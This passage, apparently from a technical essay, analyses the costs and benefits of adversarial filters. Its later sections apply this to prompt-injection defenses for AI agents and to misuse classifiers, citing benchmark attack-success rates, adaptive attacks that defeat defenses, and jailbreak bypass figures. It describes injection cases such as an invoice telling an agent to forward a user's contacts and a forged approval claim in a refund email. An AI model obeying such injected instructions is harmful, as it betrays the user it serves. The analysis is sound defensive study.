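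Raff and colleagues recognized this. They made exceptions for banks, governments and companies whose models become part of other companies' products, and for products that attackers can take apart. Researchers who studied the antivirus program Cylance found text that it treated as a sign of a safe file, and malicious files passed once they contained that text. Raff and colleagues thought a hardened model was one of the few workable remedies, because anyone could buy the program and examine it.

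In most other cases, they preferred cheaper measures, such as asking for a credit card at sign-up or retraining the model every few months so that old tricks stop working. For the tax office, they suggested registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key.

Their argument rests partly on having found few attacks of this kind outside research. This is weak evidence, since a successful evasion may go undetected. It also applies poorly to mail filters, because spammers have disguised their messages for decades. The advice to compare a hardened model with a sign-up fee or a cryptographic key is sound for any filter.

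### Rare losses and unlucky senders

The utility function adds up average losses, so it can give the same score to very different risks. Suppose a company receives 100 fake invoices a week, each worth 40,000 euros, and its filter has a detection rate of 99%. If the filter misses each attack independently, one gets through in an average week, and the company will almost never miss more than five. Suppose instead that the filter catches every attack in 99 weeks out of 100, and in the remaining week the attackers find a disguise that always works. The average loss is 40,000 euros a week in both cases, but in the second the company can lose 4 million euros in one week.

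Raising V doesn't distinguish these cases, because V applies to each attack separately. One measure that does is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of weeks. It is about 176,000 euros when misses are independent and 4 million when they happen together. If the defender gives CVaR a weight of 10% and the average loss a weight of 90%, the weighted sum is about 54,000 euros a week in the first case and 436,000 in the second.

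If the defender lists the possible scenarios and their probabilities, she can include CVaR in a linear program. However, her records may not contain a case in which one disguise works everywhere, so she has to think of that scenario herself and largely guess its probability. The same difficulty arises in Raff and colleagues' assessment of poisoning attacks, which multiplies a probability of about zero by a large loss to get an expected loss of about zero. But if the loss is 100 million euros, the expected loss is 100 euros at a probability of one in a million and 100,000 euros at one in a thousand, and few defenders could tell those probabilities apart.

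How a filter randomizes can also affect this risk. If it makes a separate draw for each message, lucky and unlucky draws largely cancel out over a week. If it draws one threshold for the whole week, a lenient draw lets many attacks through. The average loss from a given set of attacks is the same either way, but the worst weeks are worse with a single weekly draw.

The objective also does not account for how false positives are distributed among senders. The mail filter in the first example blocks 999 benign messages a week. If every message has the same G, the utility is the same whether these are one message from each of 999 senders or all the mail from ten small suppliers. G measures a message's value to the defender, so it excludes the supplier's own loss unless the defender chooses to add it. New suppliers are especially at risk because the classifier has seen little of their mail, and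 if the filter blocks all of it, the classifier's estimate for them never improves.

The defender could raise G for a sender whose mail she has recently blocked by mistake, or limit how often the filter blocks each kind of message. But in the example with a, b and c, a limit that made her accept at least half of every kind of message would lower her best utility from 0.40 to 0.05. The limit on blocking a would also apply to attackers who send it.

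### Caps and the prices they imply

A defender who can't put a value on errors may prefer a hard cap, such as a false positive rate of at most 1%. *Using Double Oracle Algorithm for Classification of Adversarial Actions* (Šilhavý, 2019) compares caps with a weighted penalty for false positives. Šilhavý chose a cap because he thought the weight would be hard to set without testing or a good understanding of the problem.

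Šilhavý capped the average false positive rate across the classifiers that the defender chooses among at random. With a cap of 1%, the defender can use a classifier with a 10% false positive rate a tenth of the time, as long as the others block nothing benign. Applying the cap to each classifier would rule this out, and would require training methods that can respect such a limit, which he noted few can.

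A cap still implies a price. If the filter blocks every message for which p exceeds t, this is the best policy only if t = G / (G + V), so:

V = G · (1 − t) / t

Blocking whenever p exceeds 0.01 therefore implies V = 99 G. If a benign message is worth 2 euros, the defender is acting as if each attack costs 198 euros. If attacks actually cost about 5,000 euros, her threshold is too high.

A cap on the false positive rate implies a range for V relative to G, and that range changes with the base rate. A cap of 1% makes the mail filter use its middle threshold. That threshold is best if V is between 47 G and 4,440 G when 1 message in 1,000 is an attack, or between about 470 G and 44,000 G when 1 in 10,000 is. If attacks become rarer and the company keeps its cap, it may block many more benign messages for each attack it stops than it intended.

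Caps on missed attacks can be even more expensive. Suppose the company that receives pill advertisements and customers' orders requires its filter to catch 99% of the advertisements. The filter then blocks 999 orders a week, worth 49,950 euros, to stop 99 advertisements that would each have wasted 1 euro of somebody's time. The company loses about 505 euros in orders for each advertisement it stops. It could also miss its target as soon as the advertisers changed their messages, because it measured the 99% on old ones.

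A cap on false positives protects the defender if she greatly overestimates V, because a capped filter keeps most of the benign traffic, while an uncapped one may block almost everything. But if V really is that high, the cap forces her to accept attacks she should have blocked. For example, a 1% cap would hold the company with the fake invoices to its middle threshold. It would then miss an average of one fake invoice a week and lose 40,000 euros, while the newsletters it delivers are worth only about 10,000 euros.

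## Filters for language models and AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as programs that read email, search the web or make payments. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. For example, a user might ask her agent to summarize her hotel invoices, one of which contains an instruction to forward her contacts to a stranger. In a misuse request, the user is the attacker and asks the model for help with something harmful, such as making a weapon. A jailbreak is an attempt to get such a request past a model's safeguards.

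Developers use filters against both, and the terms of the utility function apply to each.

| Term | Prompt injection | Misuse request |
|---|---|---|
| x | Text that a tool returns, or an action the agent is about to take | The user's request, often together with the model's reply |
| G(x) | Value of using harmless text or taking a legitimate action | Value of answering a legitimate request |
| V(x) | Loss if the agent does what the attacker wants | Harm if the model helps a malicious user |
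| p(x) | Probability that an attacker wrote or caused x | Probability that the user intends harm |
| q(x) | Probability that the filter removes the text or stops the action | Probability that the filter refuses the request |

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, explain why misuse requests and prompt injections need different defenses. Refusing a misuse request is often right, because nobody with a legitimate aim loses anything. A prompt injection arrives in the middle of a task for an innocent user, who still wants it done. The best outcome is for the agent to ignore the injection and finish the task. Vorobeychik's formula has no term for this outcome, because it assigns every blocked attack a value of zero.

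### Three measures of an agent's defense

Researchers who test agents now usually report three rates. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, define them as follows:

- Benign utility (BU) is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack (UA) is the share of user tasks that it completes when the data contain an injection.
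- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent follows the injected instructions or does something else unsafe.

An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's task in the same run, so utility under attack (UA) and attack success rate (ASR) can add up to more than 100%. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore also counts the tasks that an agent completes without the attack succeeding. The undefended agent completed 61% of tasks under attack, but only 40% without the attack succeeding.

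To convert the three rates into the defender's utility, let π be the share of tasks in which the agent meets an injection. Suppose a completed task is worth G, a failed one is worth nothing, and a successful attack costs V. A task without an injection is then worth G · BU on average, and a task with one is worth G · UA − V · ASR. The average utility per task is:

U = (1 − π) · G · BU + π · (G · UA − V · ASR)

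If the filter stops a whole task with probability q, the agent is otherwise perfect but obeys every injection, and a task with an injection is worth nothing to the user, then BU and ASR are both 1 − q and UA is 0. The formula becomes (1 − q) · [(1 − π) · G − π · V], which is the earlier formula for static attackers.

The conversion treats every task as equally valuable and every successful attack as equally harmful. Benchmarks do the same when they average over tasks, so a leaked calendar entry counts as much as a fraudulent bank transfer. Failing a task can also be worse than not attempting it, for example if the agent books the wrong flight.

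### When a defense pays for itself

A defense is worth using if it raises U. Writing the subscripts D for the agent with the defense and N for the agent without it, the change in utility is:

U_D − U_N = (1 − π) · G · (BU_D − BU_N) + π · G · (UA_D − UA_N) + π · V · (ASR_N − ASR_D)

If the defense lowers the attack success rate, the change is positive when:

V / G > [ ((1 − π) / π) · (BU_N − BU_D) − (UA_D − UA_N) ] / (ASR_N − ASR_D)

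The numerator is the benign utility the defense loses for each attacked task, minus any tasks it saves from attacks. The denominator is the share of attacks it prevents.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues published the necessary rates for an agent based on GPT-4o, using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, bank accounts, travel bookings and Slack messages. Three of their defenses are useful to compare. The first is a detector that looks for injections in the text a tool returns. The second repeats the user's request to the agent after it has read that text. The third, which they call the Sanitizer, is another language model that rewrites whatever a tool returns and leaves out suspicious instructions.

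| Defense | BU | UA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Repeating the request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

The Sanitizer lowers BU by 8.9 percentage points, raises UA by 19.1 points and prevents 57.7% of attacks from succeeding. If one task in 100 contains an injection, the Sanitizer increases the defender's total utility when V/G exceeds (99 × 0.0893 − 0.1914) / 0.5769, or about 15. The next table gives the break-even value of V for other attack shares.

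| Tasks with an injection | Detector instead of no defense | Sanitizer instead of no defense | Sanitizer instead of repeating the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.4 G | Pays at any V | 0.3 G |
| 1 in 10 | 8.1 G | 1.1 G | 3.6 G |
| 1 in 100 | 83 G | 15 G | 41 G |
| 1 in 1,000 | 835 G | 154 G | 411 G |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,350 G | 1,550 G | 4,110 G |

Repeating the request does better than no defense on all three rates, so on these figures it is worth doing at any value of V. The last column is therefore the relevant one for the Sanitizer. If each task is worth 2 euros and one in 1,000 contains an injection, the Sanitizer is the better choice only when a successful attack costs more than about 820 euros. That condition is easily met for an agent that can make bank transfers, but may not be for one that only looks up restaurant opening hours.

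These results depend heavily on small differences in BU. The published margins of error for BU with and without the Sanitizer are both more than 5 points, so the true drop in BU could be much smaller or larger than 8.9 points. Bhagwatkar and colleagues looked at nine tasks that the agent tended to fail once they added the Sanitizer, and attributed only two of the failures to it. In the other seven, the agent had the information it needed and made a mistake. If the Sanitizer causes the agent to fail only two of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and one task in 1,000 contains an injection, its break-even loss compared with no defense is about 35 G instead of 154 G.

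Errors in the benchmark can matter even more. Another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, gave the agent malicious tools it had not chosen and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the undefended ASR fell from about 70% to 9%. With the original figures, the Sanitizer's break-even loss is about 16 G when one task in 100 contains an injection. If the undefended ASR is really 9% and the utilities stay the same, the break-even loss rises to at least 92 G, even if the Sanitizer stops every attack.

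None of these benchmarks measures π, because the researchers decide how many tasks to attack. A company has to estimate π from its own traffic, and it will be much higher for an agent that browses the open web than for one that reads only the company's own files. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defense designed for this situation, consisting of five artificial tokens that a developer can add before the model's input when security matters and leave out when it doesn't. Adding them only for tasks in which the agent reads untrusted data limits the loss of utility to those tasks.

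### The same defenses against adaptive attackers

Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured the Sanitizer's ASR of zero against a fixed attack. They also tested the Sanitizer on AgentDojo's Slack tasks against an attacker who turned to harder methods when easier ones failed, and who finally revised the injections in response to the defense. The ASR rose to 30%.

The attack success rate (ASR) could decide whether the agent is worth running. If one task in 100 is under attack, the agent with the Sanitizer earns about 0.74 G per task at an ASR of zero, whatever V is. At an ASR of 30%, it loses money once V exceeds about 250 G.

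He and colleagues found a similar problem in seven existing defenses. They tested each with fixed attacks on 420 AgentDojo cases and with six adaptive methods, which repeatedly revise an injection based on the agent's responses. The adaptive methods take a lot of compute, so the researchers used them on only 40 cases, chosen because the undefended agent was vulnerable in them. With Qwen3-4B, the smaller of the two models tested, the highest attack success rate for each defense averaged 22% with fixed attacks and 42% with adaptive ones.

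With the PIGuard detector, for example, the average attack success rate was 3.3% for fixed attacks and 33.8% for adaptive ones, slightly worse than the 32.1% with no defense. The choice of vulnerable cases probably doesn't explain much of the increase, because the undefended agent's average rate was about the same in both tests. Naive Bayes lost its protection in much the same way in the experiments by Dalvi and colleagues.

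Other defenses stay robust by giving up utility. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defenses against an adaptive attacker on 13 benchmarks, mostly question answering and long-document tasks, and none combined high utility with a low attack success rate. Those that kept their utility were easy to break, and the more robust ones also blocked a lot of harmless text.

### Defenses said to achieve both

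Several research groups have since claimed to do better. RETA, a method from He and colleagues, trains a model to check before each action whether the action follows from the user's own request. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, instead changed how the model distributes its attention. Their method, HoS, labels each piece of text as trusted or untrusted, and each attention head learns how much weight to give each label. Zhang and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender against each other, then trained the defender further on examples of tasks completed safely under attack.

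These claims depend on the attackers in the tests. The table includes Chen and colleagues' tokens for comparison.

| Defense | Attacker | ASR without it | ASR with it | BU without it | BU with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETA (Qwen3-4B) | Six adaptive methods, 40 cases | 32.1% | 2.9% | 61.9% | 60.8% |
| HoS (Llama-3.3-70B) | Several trained attackers, including one trained against HoS | 99% | 1% | 53.7% on AgentDojo, 33.7% on AgentDyn | 58.5% on AgentDojo, 18.3% on AgentDyn |
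| CoER (Qwen3.5-9B) | One trained attacker that adapts during each task | 41.3% | 0.2% | 77.9% | 80.5% |
| DefensiveTokens (average of four small models) | Attacks optimized with full access to the model | 95.2% | 48.8% | – | Small loss |

The last row shows how much the attacker matters. Against attacks that people wrote by hand, the tokens reduced the ASR to 0.24%.

RETA was tested against the widest range of adaptive methods, including the one by Yin and colleagues, and no single method succeeded in more than 10% of cases. Its average ASR was 2.9%, but that represents seven successes in 240 tests (40 cases for each of six methods), so the true rate could easily be twice as high. RETA also sometimes rejected harmless data that the task required. In the same tests, Meta SecAlign, an earlier trained defense, had a higher ASR (12.5%) but also a higher BU (64.9%) and a much higher UA (69.2%,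 compared with 55.8% for RETA). If one task in 100 contains an injection, RETA is the better choice only when V exceeds about 44 G.

Shilov and colleagues tested HoS against attackers trained specifically against it. On a second model, GPT-OSS-20B, the best of these attackers succeeded 97% of the time without a defense and 10% with HoS. An attacker with full access to the model's internals could still succeed 50% of the time, but needed about three times as much computing power as against the undefended model. A defense of this kind increases the computing power an attack requires, which an attacker will accept if the target is valuable enough.

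Whether HoS is worth using depends on the benchmark. On AgentDojo, it improved all three rates under fixed attacks, so it would be worth using at any V. On AgentDyn, it cut BU from 33.7% to 18.3% and UA from 30.9% to 18.4%, while lowering the ASR from 18.5% to 1.4%. If one task in 100 contains an injection, HoS is then worth using only when V exceeds about 90 G. The difference probably arises because AgentDyn mixes helpful instructions into the data that the agent reads. HoS trains a model not to follow instructions in untrusted text, but Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks, such as installing software, require following them.

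CoER has the best figures in the table, from 1,187 adaptive cases that Zhang and colleagues ran three times. Every defense in this comparison faced the same attacker, which had already finished training. It could change its approach during a task after seeing the agent's response, but it couldn't practice against the finished defense as the attackers in HoS did. The ASR of 0.2% is therefore strong evidence that CoER resists this attacker, but weaker evidence that it would resist one that had practiced against CoER.

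The results from 2026 suggest that the tradeoff has become less severe, at least on these benchmarks. All three methods stopped most adaptive attacks while keeping most or all of the agent's utility on the kinds of tasks in AgentDojo. The methods are hard to rank because they were tested with different models, attackers and test cases.

### When a good case and a bad case look the same

Better training can't help an agent that lacks the information it needs. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The email is a legitimate request if the statement is true and an attack if it is false, but the wording can be identical in both cases.

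They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails to test two existing detectors. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which either claimed that the recipient's AI assistant already had permission to act or made an ordinary request. The detectors' AUROC scores were 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless email, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The ROC curve of a detector that guesses is a straight line with a slope of 1, so no threshold on it is better than both extremes, accepting everything and blocking everything.

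In one test, training against prompt injections increased unwanted replies. When the user had asked only for a summary of her mail, an agent based on Llama-3.3-70B wrongly replied to 50% of the ordinary requests, while a version of the same model with SecAlign training replied to 85%.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also proved a limit that applies to every possible filter. Suppose there are two cases in which the agent could take the same action. In the first, the action is legitimate. In the second, an attacker has arranged things and the action is harmful. The agent observes exactly the same information, o, in both. The proof is short:

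1. The agent's decision can depend only on what it observes, along with any random draw it makes. It therefore takes the action with some probability r(o), which is the same in both cases.
2. The probability of taking the harmful action is r(o).
3. The probability of blocking the legitimate action is 1 − r(o).
4. These add up to r(o) + 1 − r(o) = 1.

At least one of the two error rates must therefore be 50% or more. If the agent doesn't randomize, it gets one of the two cases wrong every time.

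The theorem treats the two errors as equally important, but the defender doesn't have to. If a share p of the cases that look like o are attacks, her expected utility for each one is:

U = r(o) · [ (1 − p) · G − p · V ]

The theorem limits her to a line of possible error rates, and she can use this formula to choose a point on it. By the threshold rule, she should set r(o) to 1 if p is below G / (G + V) and to 0 if it is above. Suppose 2% of the refund requests are forged, paying a real one immediately is worth 5 euros, and paying a forged one costs 200 euros. Paying a request is then worth 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 200, or 0.90 euros, on average, so the agent should pay them all, including the forged ones. If a forged request costs 400 euros, paying is worth −3.10 euros on average, and the agent should not pay any of them without checking.

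This assumes that p stays the same, but forgers who learn that the agent always pays will probably send more requests.

The defender can escape the line by checking the claim, for example by asking the head of department. A perfect check lets the agent pay every real request and no forged ones, which is worth (1 − p) · G per request before the cost of checking. Compared with the better of always paying and never paying, the check adds:

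value of checking = the smaller of p · V and (1 − p) · G

In the first refund example, this is the smaller of 4 euros and 4.90 euros, so she should check requests if doing so costs less than 4 euros per request. In the second, the limit is 4.90 euros.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove a company's agent will ever face two such cases. They also note that a trusted check removes the problem for any pair it can tell apart. But they argue that agents acting without supervision will meet more and more of these cases, because attackers can invent an unlimited variety of claims and each check covers only some of them. This prediction about future attacks is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof.

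Their other experiments suggest that information that is easy to provide can help a lot. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked an agent to do one thing the user had authorized and to send one message outside the company, which she had not authorized. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the scenarios, and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the user had also told the agent that outside messages needed her approval, the rates fell to 12% and zero. Nobody had designed these emails to deceive the agent, so a determined attacker might still get around the instruction.

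### A classifier for misuse requests

The base rate of attacks is usually much lower for misuse filters than for defenses against prompt injection, because almost no chatbot users want to build a weapon. Misuse filters therefore need a very low false positive rate.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published both error rates for one such filter. *Constitutional Classifiers*, its January 2025 paper, describes the method. A language model writes many example conversations based on a list of permitted and forbidden topics, and the researchers train classifiers on them. One classifier screens the user's request and another screens the model's reply as it appears. In a test with 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the share of ordinary conversations that the model refused by 0.38 percentage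 points, which wasn't statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. These figures are for an updated version, developed after a prototype refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic began using classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

If a share π of requests are jailbreak attempts, the classifiers stop 0.816 · π of them and wrongly refuse 0.0038 · (1 − π) ordinary requests. They are worth using when:

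V / G > ((1 − π) / π) · 0.0038 / 0.816

If one request in a million is an attempt, V must exceed about 4,700 G. For an answer worth 10 cents, that is about 470 euros, far less than the harm from a weapon that could kill many people.

The calculation leaves out the cost of running the classifiers, which added 23.7% to the computation for each request. If an answer costs 1 cent to compute, the classifiers add about 0.24 cents per request, six times the average cost of wrong refusals (0.04 cents per request). With both costs included, the break-even loss is about 3,400 euros.

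*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from January 2026, describes a successor that addresses both problems. One classifier screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to a second, which uses more computation. Anthropic's researchers reported that the system refused 0.05% of production traffic and needed one-fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads every conversation in full. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight of their forbidden test questions. This is a different measure from the earlier 4.4%, so the two versions' bypass rates can't be compared directly.

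A bypass rate per attempt also understates what a persistent user can do. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, a user who made 50 attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, however, and a single answer may be of little use to someone who needs help with many steps.

### Access tiers for vetted users

Legitimate users and attackers sometimes make the same request. A security engineer may need a program that exploits a known flaw to test her company's servers, and a criminal may want the same program to break into them. A filter that receives only the text of the request has to treat the two people alike, just as the agent did with the refund emails.

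An access tier adds information about who is asking. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals verify their identity and then use the company's models for work that its safeguards might otherwise block. The text of a request, G and V all stay the same, but the features x now include whether the user is verified, and p(x) is lower for those who are.

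Suppose 5% of the requests for such a program come from criminals. Helping a legitimate user is worth 20 euros and helping a criminal costs 1,000 euros, so the cut-off is 20 / 1,020, or about 2%. Without tiers, the developer should refuse everyone. Now suppose half of the legitimate users become verified, but only 1% of the criminals manage to. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a verified user is a criminal are:

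(5 / 95) × (0.01 / 0.5) = 0.00105

The probability for verified users is about 0.1%, well below the cut-off, so the developer should help them. Among everyone else, it rises to 9.4%, because many legitimate users have left that group. A developer who adds a tier for verified users therefore also has a reason to be stricter with the rest.

Per 100 requests, the developer helps an average of 47.5 legitimate users, which is worth 950 euros, and 0.05 criminals, which costs 50 euros. Her utility is 900 euros, compared with zero for refusing everyone and −3,100 euros for helping everyone. Half of the legitimate users still get no help, including those who can't or would rather not prove their identity.

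Criminals can adapt to this policy by forging documents or by stealing or buying verified accounts. In the example, the tier stops being worthwhile once 19% of criminals gain access to it. Checking identities only at registration would not reveal that an account was stolen later, so the developer also has to monitor how verified users behave.
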